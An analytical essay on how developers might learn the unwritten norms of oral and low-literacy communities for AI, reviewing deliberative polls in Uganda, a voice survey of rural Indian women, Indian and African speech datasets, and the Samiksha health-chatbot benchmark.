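Impartiality was the largest category in the STELA rules and nearly absent from the other rule sets. Participants disliked answers that favoured one group or treated one culture as normal. One person in a Latino session said it would be strange for a chatbot to introduce the United States by mentioning its power and then its reputation for gun violence, as it might do with other countries.

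Part of the gap comes from how the researchers labelled the rules. They put a STELA rule against prejudice towards racial, cultural or religious groups under "impartial", but put freedom from discrimination, which Claude's rules mention, under "rights-respecting". So a ruleset that scores 0% on impartiality may still require equal treatment.

The choice of dialogues also influenced the result. People who spend 90 minutes on conversations that demean their own group will naturally talk about bias. The lack of STELA rules about privacy or the long-term dangers of AI is weak evidence that participants didn't care about these topics, since the dialogues were about other things. Comparisons between the four groups are even weaker evidence. Helpfulness made up 26.7% of the labels for Southeast Asians and 9.5% for women, but those percentages represent only eight and two labels, from groups of 12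 people each.

The developers' rulesets are no longer current. Sparrow was a DeepMind research chatbot from 2022, and the rules for Claude and Llama 2 date from 2023. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced Claude's 2023 principles, a bare list, with a new constitution that explains why the company wants the model to behave in certain ways. A developer who takes this approach may get more from the reasons participants gave than from a 39th rule, but most of those reasons are lost when researchers turn the discussion into rules.

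STELA dealt with people who have little say in how developers build AI, which is a different problem from having unwritten norms. There is plenty of English text by and about women and African Americans. Bergman and colleagues call for repeating the process outside the United States, but many people could not take part in a process that relies on a survey and sample dialogues on a screen.

### Two polls on Mount Elgon

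In 2014, Makerere University in Uganda and Stanford University ran two Deliberative Polls in the Mount Elgon region, with money from the American aid agency USAID. In a Deliberative Poll, a random sample of people answer a questionnaire, receive a balanced briefing, discuss the issues in small moderated groups, question a panel of experts, and then answer the same questionnaire again. This is meant to estimate what the whole population would think if everyone could consider the issues properly. Organisers had not previously used the method with a mostly low-literacy population. Fishkin, Mayega and colleagues (2017) tested whether it would still work in *Applying Deliberative Democracy in Africa*.

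The polls took place in two farming districts of about 200,000 people each. Butaleja has floods and Bududa has landslides, one of which killed more than 360 people in March 2010, according to the Eastern Africa Resilience Innovation Lab's *Improving the success of resettlement through participatory dialogue* (2026), a policy brief from the polls' organisers. The government moved survivors to a district in western Uganda, but many came back. An advisory group of academics, officials and aid organisations drew up 36 policy options on resettlement, land use and population growth for the participants to consider.

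Interviewers picked households at random, then a person within each one. In Bududa they interviewed 210 people, and 201 of them completed both days of discussion. In Butaleja they interviewed 232, and 217 completed both days. Participants received about seven dollars a day plus travel costs. In Bududa 10% had no schooling and 58% had only primary schooling; in Butaleja the figures were 8% and 57%. The study doesn't give a literacy rate, and some of those who went to primary school may read poorly or not at all.

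Participants did not need to read, because the briefings were on video and interviewers asked each person the questions aloud, which took 35 to 40 minutes. Participants rated the importance of each option from zero to ten. In Bududa, 14 groups of 12 to 15 people talked with moderators who knew Lumasaba, the main local language. Neema, Bua and colleagues (2018) analysed recordings of these discussions in *Community Perspective on Policy Options for Resettlement Management*, after their team had transcribed and, where necessary, translated them.

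Ratings changed significantly on 11 questions in each district. In Butaleja, the share of people who thought it important to ban settlement in high-risk areas rose from 46% to 67%. In Bududa, support for raising money for local disaster committees rose from 58% to 79%. Support for making communities responsible for clearing silt from riverbeds rose from 52% to 64% in Bududa but fell from 55% to 42% in Butaleja, where people had come to realise how much work and machinery it would take.

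In Butaleja, support for warnings by text message fell from 60% to 42%, while support for sirens rose from 79% to 92%. Fishkin and colleagues suspect that unreliable electricity and phone coverage changed people's minds. The recordings from Bududa suggest another reason. One participant there said that some people with phones could not read a message, because they had learned only which button to press before putting the phone to their ear. Others pointed out that few people owned phones, and that most of those who did were men. A written consultation would have missed people who could not read the warnings.

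### Who influenced whom

Critics of deliberation worry that men, older people and the better educated will impose their views. Fishkin and colleagues tested this by tracking how each small group's average rating of each option moved. In Bududa, the ratings moved towards the men's starting position only 21% of the time, the older participants' 47% of the time and the more educated participants' 24% of the time. The figures for Butaleja were 25%, 53% and 42%. Ratings moved further from the middle of the scale about half the time, so groups didn't generally drift towards extremes, though some theories predict that they would.

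This is good evidence against simple domination, but the 21% figure is curiously low. If the men's opinions had no special influence, one would expect groups to move towards them about half the time. Women may have started with higher ratings, and everyone's ratings may then have tended to rise, but the article gives no explanation. The test also didn't measure who spoke, so a woman could have said nothing all weekend and still changed her mind in the direction of other women.

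Men were overrepresented in the samples, at 58.7% in Bududa and 66% in Butaleja. Interviewers chose each participant from a list of household residents given by the first person they met there, and some of these lists may have left out women. Fishkin and colleagues reply that the results still reflected women's interests, since encouraging girls as well as boys to go to school was the top priority in Bududa and the second in Butaleja. But support for this was already 96% and 97% before the discussions, so its high ranking is weak evidence that women were able to influence them.

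Moderators might have had more influence than any participant. Fishkin and colleagues cite an experiment in São Tomé and Príncipe in which discussion leaders strongly affected the outcome. Those leaders were free to argue for their own opinions, whereas the Ugandan moderators were trained to stay neutral. In Bududa, though, the moderators all had at least a bachelor's degree and most participants had not gone beyond primary school, so participants may have looked to the moderators for cues. Nobody surveyed the moderators' opinions, so it is impossible to check whether the groups moved towards them.

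Fishkin and colleagues also report no comparison group that answered the questions twice without discussion. Some of the change in answers may have come from answering again, as may have happened with the Nicaraguan villagers who heard the trolley problem more than once.

The purpose of the deliberation also matters. The Eastern Africa Resilience Innovation Lab starts from the problem that people do not co-operate with government measures, and it recommends dialogue as a way to win their support. It lists beliefs that needed correcting, such as the idea that planting trees brings more rain and therefore more landslides. Correcting false beliefs about landslides makes sense, but anyone trying to learn a community's norms should be wary of a process that its organisers value for changing people's minds.

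Still, some of the participants' priorities went against official policy. The authorities had been replacing village clinics and schools with fewer, larger ones, but people in Bududa ranked more village clinics second and one-room schools in remote areas third, because sick people and small children could not travel far. Parents also feared that girls would be assaulted on a long walk to school. According to Fishkin and colleagues, officials listened, although they remained free to ignore the results.

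### What people said beyond the ratings

The polls dealt with policy, but in the Bududa discussions people also explained what they expected of one another. Many had reservations about moving in with relatives. One speaker said that even a brother who had fed at the same breast would eventually turn you out if you arrived with your children. Others thought it was better to put up with some quarrelling for a short time than to die in a landslide. According to Neema and colleagues, people could accept a short stay until the danger passed, but not an open-ended one. This is a norm about the limits of hospitality, which a rating from zero to ten cannot express.

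The norm was less clear by the time it reached policymakers. Fishkin and colleagues list greater support for helping host families among the changes in Bududa, but not greater willingness to stay with them. The organisers' policy brief nevertheless says that more people in Bududa came to agree with temporary relocation to relatives' homes during heavy rains. If the brief relies on the question about helping hosts, it has presented concern for overburdened hosts as support for sending people to stay with them.

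People also had reasons for wanting to stay nearby that the ratings could not capture. Most groups would accept resettlement somewhere in greater Masabaland, where people share their language and they could continue *Imbalu*, the circumcision ritual that makes boys into men. One person pointed out that people could walk home from there if there was trouble, even with no money. The policy brief quotes a former local council chief who no longer lived near their constituents, and someone who said, "We were born here and we must be buried here." A high score for one of the 36 options, putting new settlements near people's farms, could reflect any of these reasons, or just a wish to keep growing bananas.

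In another group, a participant recalled that there used to be one drumbeat for a circumcision and another for when somebody had brewed beer, and suggested a new one for landslides. Everyone would understand such a warning, including people who could not read. The organisers had asked about sirens and text messages, and heard about the drums only because they had left time for discussion.

So deliberation can work without literacy, at least on practical questions that people have lived with for years. It may be harder with AI, because a farmer who has never used a chatbot has no comparable experience to draw on. Neither poll was designed to find tacit norms, although some emerged. *Deliberation for Development* describes a later deliberative poll in one of the poorest parts of Ghana.

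### Who chooses the subject

In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to design ways for the public to help decide how AI should behave. Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, studied the teams' reports and heard from members of six teams. They found that OpenAI's call for proposals and most of the resulting projects assumed that participation had to work on a large scale, follow one standard format, and concern a single general-purpose model. The call and most projects also assumed that a representative sample of the public would produce abstract principles and should aim to agree on them.

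These assumptions suit oral communities badly. The call was for experiments with at least 500 people, preferably run online. Kunwinjku has about 2,000 speakers, so a single experiment of that size would need a quarter of them. A representative national sample might include none.

Some of the teams used other approaches. Recursive Public grouped participants' statements by theme and displayed the disagreements, so that people could start in-person negotiations from them. Ubuntu-AI worked with African artists on an image generator that would trace each picture back to the artists whose work had influenced it, so that they could receive credit and payment. Inclusive AI tested voting methods with disabled people in the United States and people from the global South. Satisfaction with the process did not differ significantly between those two groups, but did differ between people who trusted AI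 and people who didn't. Moats and Ganguly suggest that sceptics may need a human moderator.

Moats and Ganguly also ran a small focus group with teachers in Kolkata. The teachers had ChatGPT write quiz questions, one of which used the English sentence about the quick brown fox. The researchers asked whether this was too foreign for the pupils, and a teacher said it wasn't. When the researchers then had ChatGPT produce a more local version, about the festival of Durga Puja, the teachers laughed. The researchers could not tell whether the teachers were charmed or making fun of it. One teacher did worry that if ChatGPT gave similar questions to teachers all over the country, pupils would learn to predict the quiz.

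The researchers had expected cultural stereotyping to be the main problem but found that the teachers had other concerns. STELA built its dialogues around a similar expectation. Participants added themes when its moderator asked what was missing, but by then they had discussed offensive answers at length. In Uganda, an advisory group chose the 36 options, but did so after focus groups and interviews in both districts.

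Moats and Ganguly found the teachers through personal contacts, and a few teachers can raise a concern but can't show how many others share it. Fishkin and colleagues prefer random samples for this reason, and because open meetings attract people who feel strongly or want something. The two approaches can be combined. The Bududa poll took a random sample from a single district, was held in the district's own language, and recorded hours of open conversation. A developer could do the same, starting with a few informal conversations to find out what people want to discuss.

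A harder objection is that participants may have no power over what happens to their conclusions. Moats and Ganguly quote Marci Harris of the civic group Pop Vox, who argues that an exercise cannot be democratic unless its result is binding, and that with nothing at stake it is "market research". OpenAI said that its pilots were not binding, and many of the teams got the impression that the company was not very interested in their results. Bergman and colleagues also leave open how developers should use their rules. Good moderation cannot fix this, because a group may deliberate well and still have no way of knowing whether anybody acted on what it said.

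### Summaries, rules and stories

Reading transcripts takes a long time, and language models can summarise thousands of comments at little expense. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, favour using AI to support deliberation, but they cite a finding by Zhu and colleagues that models' summaries systematically under-report minority views. The summaries also changed with the order in which the models received the comments. A model summarising the Bududa discussions might well have left out the drums and mentioned only sirens.

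Human summarisers have their own biases. STELA's researchers kept every rule that either of them had drafted. This protected minority views, but it could also misrepresent a community, because a remark by one of nine Latino participants could become a rule attributed to Latino people, with nothing to show that the others disagreed or had no opinion. A summary would be fairer if it said roughly how many people took each side and what the dissenters' reasons were.

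Enríquez and colleagues reply that deliberation run entirely by people can involve only a few hundred participants at a time, and that models can also translate, simplify language and read text aloud for people who would otherwise be left out. They want people to check whatever a model writes. Their approach is sensible for a national debate with tens of thousands of comments. A village produces far less talk, and a few people who know the language can listen to all of it. Automation is needed mainly when a developer wants to hear from hundreds of such villages, whose languages models may handle badly.

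Even a perfect summary may be a poor guide for a model. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, argue that plain text is a weak way to store values, because a sentence such as "be helpful" doesn't say what helpfulness is or how it relates to other values. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, a helpful model might supply them so that the student passes, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. The text doesn't specify which response is right, and the model may interpret it differently next time. Corrections can also have unexpected effects. If developers add "but be safe" after an accident, the model may stop giving medical advice altogether. People also tend to offer slogans when asked for their values, and a model can't tell from a list of sentences which are slogans and which are considered beliefs.

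Edelman and colleagues want a more structured record that includes the reasons for a value and how it connects with others. One existing method has a chatbot ask people what they would pay attention to when making a difficult choice, such as how to respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. This can draw out more than "pro-life" or "pro-choice". But Edelman and colleagues admit that their general approach is still mostly theoretical. Moats and Ganguly, who examined an OpenAI grant project that used this method, worry that searching for shared values produces statements too general to use. Americans of both parties may agree that the wisdom of elders is important, but that doesn't settle when a chatbot should send somebody to an elder, or to which one.

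Another grant project, Case Law for AI, collected judgements about particular situations. In one, a user asks what to do about a guest who has overstayed their welcome. The team varied details such as how long the guest had been there, and asked people to choose the best response to each version. The method resembles anthropologists' vignettes, and it would suit what people in Bududa said about relatives. One could ask how a brother should treat his guests after three days of rain, and then after three months. People can listen to the cases and answer aloud. But somebody has to guess which details matter. An American would probably think of the lease, and might not think to ask whose turn it was to host the family.

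A more radical proposal is to leave out the rules and train models on stories that community members write about how an AI assistant ought to behave. Developers have already tried training on such stories, mostly machine-written, late in pretraining or just after it. Some found that this helped models apply later training to new situations, though results with the most advanced models have been mixed. A story can keep much of what was lost in STELA's rules, such as who was talking to whom and why an answer hurt. It can also show in practice a norm that its author could not have stated.

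Asking for written stories would exclude the people this approach could help most, but they could tell their stories aloud for someone to transcribe and probably translate. It is unclear how many stories a small community would need to contribute to make any difference to a model trained on a vast amount of other text. Stories are also harder to check than rules. Someone can read a list of 38 rules aloud at a meeting, and people can object to the ones they dislike. But nobody can list what a model has learned from a thousand stories, so the community would have to put cases to the model and judge its answers.

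## A voice survey of women with little schooling in northern India

Moderated discussion takes a long time to organise, and some subjects are hard to raise in front of neighbours. A phone call is cheaper and can be more private. In November and December 2025, Maurya compared ways of asking such questions of 315 married women in four rural districts: Shrawasti and Bahraich in Uttar Pradesh, and Darbhanga and Madhubani in Bihar. Of the women, 38% had no schooling and 44% had only primary education. The study reports how many questions they answered, but not what they said.

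### Ten questions in six formats

The survey had ten questions, all from academic research on women's empowerment. It began with the woman's age, her schooling and whether her household fell below the official poverty line. The next questions covered whether she could usually go out alone if she needed to, spend small sums without permission, and work outside the home. The last four covered menstruation, contraception and who mainly decides whether she will have another child. Every woman heard or read the same questions in one of six formats.

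| Format | How it worked | Volunteers | Women | Average questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | A volunteer read the questions aloud and wrote down the answers | 4 | 60 | 4.6 |
| Web form | Questions appeared on a phone screen, with a button to hear them | 4 | 60 | 5.1 |
| Web voice | A synthetic voice read the questions and the woman tapped an answer | 3 | 45 | 6.8 |
| Plain phone call | A synthetic voice asked in standard Hindi and the woman answered aloud | 4 | 60 | 7.4 |
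| Respectful phone agent | The voice spoke more slowly, greeted her respectfully, reassured her and reminded her that she could skip questions | 3 | 45 | 8.3 |
| Respectful agent with local touches | The voice also used local forms of address and murmurs such as "hmm" and "I understand" | 3 | 45 | 8.9 |

Local health workers chose the voice and much of the wording for the last two formats. These ASHA workers are women who provide basic health care in their own villages and know how people there talk. Each of the 21 volunteers who ran the survey consulted three of them, and the majority decided. The health workers listed local greetings and forms of address, including how these differ by age and education. They then listened to five synthetic Hindi voices, picked the one that sounded closest to local speech and best suited to delicate questions, and checked whether sample questions sounded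 natural in it. The survey used different female voices in Uttar Pradesh and Bihar as a result.

The questions ran from mild to sensitive, so the difference between 4.6 and 8.9 answers is proportionally larger on the sensitive ones. If nearly everyone answered the three background questions, women gave about 1.6 answers each about their freedom or health in the paper interviews, and about 5.9 with the most elaborate agent. Across all formats, 263 women answered the question about going out alone, 178 answered the first one about menstruation, and 86 answered the one about having another child.

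Those 86 women may differ from the women who stopped earlier. If women whose husbands make the decision are more likely to hang up before that question, the remaining answers will make wives in the district look freer than they are. A model trained on those answers would misrepresent these women even if every respondent told the truth.

### How far to trust the result

Maurya attributes part of the gain to the move from text to voice. In the paper interviews, though, a volunteer already read out each question and the woman answered aloud. The phone call removed the volunteer sitting opposite her, which may matter more than not having to read when the subject is menstruation. *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), a test of an AI interviewer on an American survey panel, cites older research in which people gave less biased answers to sensitive questions when no human asked them.

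In other studies, automated calls did worse than human interviewers. *AI Telephone Surveying* also cites a comparison in which 24% of people broke off automated calls partway, against 2% with a human interviewer. In rural Pakistan, *Easy, Informative, and Cheap?* compared the two among 12,017 people whom two charities had helped. Automated calls had a 57% lower pick-up rate, a 92% lower consent rate and a 91% lower completion rate. People said they mistrusted the calls, were busy or didn't want to use up their phone credit. The Pakistani calls were fixed recordings, whereas the Indian agents could respond to hesitation and a local volunteer had recruited the women. Using the same agents to call strangers would probably get far fewer answers.

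The volunteers are also the weakest point in the design. Each used a single format with all 15 of their participants, and Maurya assigned the formats by what was practical, not at random. Each format therefore had only three or four volunteers, and in Bihar all but one of the formats had only one volunteer each. One hurried or disliked volunteer could worsen the results for a whole format. Maurya compared the volunteers within each format and found no significant differences, but with so few volunteers the test could easily have missed a real one.

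The main statistical test treats the 315 women as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. A stricter analysis would compare the volunteers' averages. Even if the format made no difference, under random assignment all three volunteers with the most elaborate agent would outscore all four with the paper form one time in 35. That result would be decent evidence for a pilot, but much weaker than the reported probability of less than one in a thousand suggests.

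Even on the generous test, the rise from 8.3 to 8.9 was not statistically significant, so there is little reason to think the kinship terms and murmurs helped. The rise from 7.4 to 8.3 was significant, but the new voice, slower speech and reassurance were introduced together, so there is no way to tell which of them helped.

A bigger problem is that completion is weak evidence of truthfulness, since a woman can finish the survey by giving whatever answers seem safest. Researchers can check the answers on some subjects. *A novel automated participant-recorded dietary data collection method using low-cost mobile phones*, for example, assessed the validity of what rural Ugandan women with little literacy reported about their diets by automated call. Norms are harder to check, but a second interview with someone the woman trusts would be a start.

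The wording also limits what anyone could learn about norms. If a woman says she isn't allowed out alone, she may be describing what the whole village expects or only what her husband demands. To find out, the agent would have to ask what people would say if she went anyway, but it accepted only answers that matched a fixed list of options.

### Does a warm voice reduce the pressure?

Maurya meant the respectful agent to make women feel less pressured. When a woman hesitated, it could tell her to take her time because there was no right or wrong answer. But a woman who goes quiet when a stranger asks about contraception may be politely declining to answer, and the agent treated her silence as something to overcome. The scoring also counted refusals against the survey. Women had the right to skip a question, but a skipped question lowered completion as much as one left unanswered because the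 woman had hung up.

Some evidence suggests that familiarity helps. Baseler and Chen (2026) randomly assigned small-business owners in Uganda either an interviewer who had surveyed them before or a new one. Few results changed, but people gave new interviewers significantly more socially desirable answers. However, the familiar interviewers had met these people before, while the Indian agent only imitated an acquaintance. A respectful kinship term may also remind a woman of her place in the family just before a question about who in the family decides. On Yasawa, spending a few minutes listing thoughts or actions changed people's moral judgements, so a form of address might also change her answer.

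Neither the women nor the health workers knew that the voice was a machine. A woman who heard "I understand" after talking about her periods had good reason to think another woman was listening. Maurya worried that explaining AI to people with little experience of it would confuse them, but acknowledges that not telling them weakens their consent. No ethics board had approved the study. The polling company Gallup warns that getting consent through an AI interviewer may not be legal in some countries, including the United States.

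Some of the high completion rate may therefore depend on women not knowing they were talking to an AI. Maurya plans to compare calls that disclose this with calls that don't. It would also help to assign warm and plain voices at random and compare the answers. If more women admitted to the warm voice that they disagreed with their husbands, that would suggest it lowered the pressure on them. If the warm voice only drew more agreement, it may have added pressure.

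### What gets lost between the voice and the record

Suppose a woman pauses, then answers the question about going out with "I can go if my mother-in-law knows where." When a survey collects answers as speech, recording, speech recognition, translation and coding can each remove part of what she meant.

A recording captures a woman's words and some of her tone, but not her face or who else is in the room. For *Recognizing Every Voice*, Joshi, George and colleagues (2025) collected speech from 277 rural women who speak Bhojpuri, a language of northern India. Few of the women had smartphones, and connections were poor, so the team moved the recording to village health centres, where a coordinator or health worker stayed with each woman throughout to help with the app. This worked well for questions about farming or government schemes, but it would be a bad way to ask about a marriage, because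 the helper would hear the answers. A phone call needs no helper, but the agent cannot tell whether a husband is listening on the loudspeaker.

Quality checks can then discard useful evidence. *VAANI* (Pulikodan, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a very large Indian speech collection in which software flags any recording with a silence of more than a second in the middle, and reviewers confirm that only one person is speaking. *AfriVoices-KE* (Wanzare, Amol and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a Kenyan collection, pauses and slow speech accounted for 9.4% of rejections, and transcribers also rejected recordings with several speakers. These rules make sense for training speech software, but in a survey about norms, the pause before "I can go" is informative, and so is a mother-in-law who interrupts to correct the answer. The Kenyan transcribers did at least mark pauses of over two seconds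 in the recordings they kept.

Speech recognition turns sound into text, so somebody has to decide how to spell the words. Joshi and colleagues found no established guidelines for transcribing Bhojpuri, so they wrote some with language experts, using Hindi as a reference. Transcribers replayed unfamiliar local words and consulted one another about spellings. One person typically produced 20 minutes of transcript in a working day of six to eight hours. At that pace, one transcriber would need about 194 working days for the project's 64.8 hours of speech, before anyone checked the result. Collectors therefore turn to software, but a recogniser trained mostly on Hindi may replace an unfamiliar Bhojpuri word with a similar-sounding Hindi one.

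Small speech-recognition errors add up over the course of a form. *FormBharo* (Dalmia, Midha and Doshi, 2026) describes a phone agent that enrols low-income mothers in a health programme in rural Maharashtra. A recogniser transcribes what the caller says, and a language model picks out her answers. Fixed rules check the answers and choose the next question, then a second model words the question and a synthetic voice reads it out. The researchers tested parts of this system on 960 simulated calls, assembled from recordings by five women, some made in noisy places or far from the microphone. With perfect transcripts, most of the language models filled in nearly every field correctly. With transcripts from three real recognisers, accuracy on individual answers fell by 0.4 to 3.1 percentage points, but the median accuracy of the finished forms fell by 7.4 to 13.6 points.

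Dalmia and colleagues can catch some mistakes because a phone number must have ten digits and a birth date can't be in the future. No such rule would show that the software had missed the word "if" in the woman's answer, because the sentence would still make sense without it.

Even when the software transcribes a sentence correctly, translation can change its meaning. Madva and colleagues point out that the usual Hindi for "I own this house" is closer to "this house is mine", which expresses belonging more than ownership. A wife might say this about her husband's family home without meaning that she legally owns it. If a translator turned it into a property claim, a study of women's independence would count her as an owner. Hindi speakers can also change word order for emphasis, and an English translation may lose that emphasis.

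Coding then puts the answer into a category. In a survey with fixed options, "I can go if my mother-in-law knows where" has to be recorded as a yes or a no, which drops the condition, even though the condition is the norm. With open-ended material, the loss is harder to see. Video Volunteers, an organisation that trains people in poor Indian districts to film local problems, uses AI to find themes in its archive. People had tagged only 85 of 472 videos as being about health, but the AI found health problems in many of the others, for example where day labourers avoided treatment so as not to lose a day's pay. That is useful to a health ministry. The organisation also praises the AI for turning everyday speech into development-sector terms such as "root causes", and says that this keeps the context, but it may not. A labourer who skips the clinic may think that a good father goes to work,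 and a label such as "barrier to health care" leaves out his reason.

Keeping the original recording makes it possible to correct any of these steps later, but it matters who holds the recording, as the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media has long insisted. Collectors could also play their summary back to the speaker and ask whether it is right, so the speaker would not need to read.

### How well software recognises little-written languages

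By 2026, speech software covered far more languages than it handled well. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) presents an open system for more than 1,600 languages. In *Voice of India*, Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues (2026) tested this system and 13 others on 536 hours of unscripted phone conversations in 15 Indian languages. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken, and allowed for different spellings.

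The lowest word error rates were 5% for Hindi, 18.4% for Bhojpuri and 24.7% for Maithili, which many people speak at home in Darbhanga and Madhubani. The larger version of the 1,600-language system got 13.7% of words wrong in Hindi and 48.2% in Maithili. If errors fell at random, the best software would get a ten-word answer entirely right about 60% of the time in Hindi and 6% in Maithili. Errors tend to cluster, so the real odds are probably better, but the gap between the two languages is still very large.

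Error rates were high in northern Bihar and mostly below 10% in Uttar Pradesh. A voice survey across the two states could therefore record one group of women fairly accurately and the other poorly, and an analyst might mistake the difference in accuracy for a difference in values. Amazon's system had an error rate of 18.7% on clips under two seconds and 10.5% on clips over five seconds, probably because short clips offer little context. Yes-or-no questions produce many short clips. Error rates were highest for people who had moved away from their home region, at 55 to 65% for Chhattisgarhi speakers in Tamil Nadu.

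Results for many African languages are poorer. Diack, Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *WAXAL*, trained three open models on new recordings in 19 languages. The best model had an average word error rate of 42%, and 76% for Ikposo, a language of Togo and Ghana. Across the languages, it got an average of only 12% of characters wrong, so many of the wrong words were nearly right. These languages often express in one long word what English says in several, and a single wrong letter makes the whole word count as an error. A reader who knows the language could often work out what the speaker meant, but a program that translates or codes the text might not.

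More recordings help speech recognition, even without transcripts. *SraVaani 1.0* (2026) describes a newer Indian recogniser that was first trained on VAANI's recordings in 105 languages. But while recordings of people talking about anything can teach a recogniser the sounds of a language, a model can learn a community's norms only if somebody talks about them.

### What people were asked to talk about

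Of the large open collections, *IndicVoices* has the most varied speaking tasks. Javed, Nawale and colleagues (2024) began it to cover India's 22 official languages.

| Collection | Languages | Hours of speech | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAANI, India | 105 | 31,255 | Describing pictures |
| IndicVoices, India | 22 | About 23,700 | Answering questions, acting out scenes, reading sentences and commands |
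| WAXAL, sub-Saharan Africa | 27 | Over 14,100 | Describing pictures; voice actors also read scripts |
| AfriVoices-KE, Kenya | 5 | About 3,000 | Answering prompts, describing pictures, reading sentences |

Sentences that people read aloud reflect the norms of whoever wrote them. Some of the reading material for *Swivuriso* (2025), a South African speech collection, came from a farming magazine and Wikipedia. Picture descriptions let people who can't read take part in their own words, but they are unlikely to reveal much about conduct. For example, a speaker can describe a well without mentioning who may draw water from it. VAANI also left people out of its pictures to protect privacy.

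The Kenyan collection comes closer, with prompts that include role plays, improvised stories and everyday situations. But contributors had to read the project's terms before signing up, and many of the prompts were written. Of the contributors, 64% had been to college or university, and only 2.6% had stopped at primary school. The recordings are in Maasai and Dholuo, but most come from people who could also have answered a written survey.

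To improve their Bhojpuri recogniser, Joshi and colleagues used 25 to 30 seconds of speech from each of 100 women to generate 100 hours of synthetic speech in their voices. Some of the sentences came from websites, and others were generated by GPT-4o and passed through Google Translate. Training on this speech, together with synthetic Hindi speech made in a similar way, cut the average error rate from 33.8% to 29.1%. This is a sensible way to teach software an accent without taking much of busy women's time. But the synthetic speech isn't evidence of rural women's views, because the sentences came from GPT-4o and the web.

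IndicVoices is the most promising source of norms, because Javed and colleagues set out to record customs and beliefs. They found that broad prompts such as "talk about politics" produced shallow answers, so they worked with journalists and linguists on about 2,500 specific questions, then revised them after trials in a rural district. They also had pairs of participants act out scenes, such as a customer bargaining with a shopkeeper over vegetables. Such scenes can show how people address one another and when it is rude to push for a lower price, even if neither speaker could state the rule. However, the scenes are performances by strangers, and a coordinator sat with participants and asked them to repeat unsatisfactory answers.

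The project also tried to prevent repetition. When people in Madurai kept naming the same temple as a notable sight, the team added hints to steer them towards other places, and it stopped using each scene after a set number of conversations. Variety helps teach software new words, but if forty people in a district independently give the same answer about how to treat a guest, someone collecting norms would want to keep all forty recordings because the repetition is evidence of a norm.

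## Samiksha: civil-society groups and paid workers testing chatbots in India

Unlike these speech collections, which were made to help software understand how people talk, the Samiksha project asked people to judge an AI system's answers. Its name comes from a Sanskrit word for careful analysis. Three organisations piloted it between June and August 2025, using health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Karya, an Indian organisation that pays people for data work, recruited and trained the workers. The Collective Intelligence Project, an American group that wants the public to have more say over AI, came up with the idea for the consultation, and Microsoft Research India advised on method.

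### From interviews to ratings

*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes three phases. In the first, researchers interviewed representatives of five civil-society organisations that work on health, four of which already ran chatbots. Most interviews were in English, and one researcher took notes instead of recording them. The researchers had planned to collect sample questions with ideal answers, but soon let the representatives talk freely about what people ask and what makes an answer good or bad. The researchers then drew eight topics from the notes, such as maternal health and senior care, and wrote example questions for each.

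Next, Karya paid five native speakers of each language ten rupees per question to write questions they might ask a doctor, nurse or pharmacist. Each wrote about 50, spread evenly over the topics, but could skip a topic. The writers revised their questions after feedback from coordinators, and the final set had 810 questions.

Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and the Indian model Sarvam-M then answered every question. Twenty-three native speakers, 12 of whom had also written questions, judged the answers. They marked each answer "yes", "somewhat" or "no" for whether it was clear, helpful, apparently accurate, and complete without rambling. They also compared answers two at a time and chose the one they personally preferred. Each time, they recorded a spoken explanation. GPT-4o and Sarvam-M also judged answers in the same two ways.

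Samiksha had no answer key, because good medical answers would have taken experts a long time to write and Hamna and colleagues thought many of the questions had no single right answer. Unlike many cultural benchmarks, the method therefore doesn't depend on a ready-made list of a community's beliefs.

### Family disagreements in medical questions

The workers' requests for advice revealed norms that nobody had asked them to describe. In one Hindi question, the writer says that older women at home want babies breastfed immediately after birth but doctors at the hospital prevent it, and asks what "we" should do. The writer takes for granted that older women have a say in newborn care and that the family will decide together. An interviewer who asked about household rules might never have learned of either assumption.

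Hamna and colleagues present this as a conflict between the authority of elders and hospital protocol. The older women's position also agrees with World Health Organization guidance, which recommends starting to breastfeed within an hour of birth. Unless there was a medical reason to wait, the women were right, and a chatbot that automatically sided with the hospital would give bad medical advice as well as slighting them.

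In a Malayalam question, a woman who had a Caesarean six years ago writes that everybody has started saying it is time for another child. She and her husband think so too, and she would like a vaginal birth this time. The question shows what people around her expect, but it doesn't show whether she minds. A chatbot could reasonably answer only the medical part, or it could ask whether she feels under pressure.

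In such cases, the civil-society organisations wanted answers to take account of a person's family and social circumstances, and warned against what Hamna and colleagues call "narrowly individualistic framings". For example, a chatbot might tell a woman who is quarrelling with her in-laws that the decision is hers alone, which may be true in law but is little help if she has to go on living with them.

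A chatbot that pays attention to the family can also give harmful advice. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit*, a woman writes in a mix of Hindi and English that her husband sometimes hits her, and that she wants to be safe without sending him to jail. A chatbot replies in English with a section of the domestic violence law. The article suggests two better answers. One offers a confidential helpline, and the other explains that a court can order her husband not to hurt her, which is different from jailing him. Both respect her wish to keep him out of jail. An answer that deferred to what her husband's family expected might tell her to put up with the violence, and the advice to consider the family doesn't by itself rule that out.

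The scoring reflected little of this advice. None of the four criteria covered whether an answer suited the user's family or community. The organisations also wanted chatbots to ask for missing details first, but the test allowed only one reply, so a reply that asked for details would probably have lost marks for being incomplete. Evaluators could raise such points in their spoken explanations, but the scores would not show them.

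### What a correlation of 0.13 means

The two model judges' scores correlated at about 0.40 with each other, but each model's scores correlated at only about 0.13 with the human evaluators' scores. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no tendency to do so. Squaring these correlations shows that one model's scores account for about 16% of the variation in the other's, but less than 2% of the variation in the human scores.

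If each judge picked the better of two randomly chosen answers, a model and the people would agree about 54% of the time, and the two models would agree with each other about 63% of the time. Tossing a coin would give 50%. These percentages are rough because they assume the scores follow bell curves, which real scores on a three-point scale don't.

The figure is low partly because the models gave nearly every answer high marks. Relative to their averages, the models' scores varied only about a quarter as much as people's did. A developer couldn't fix this by lowering every score, because answers that had tied for top marks would still be tied.

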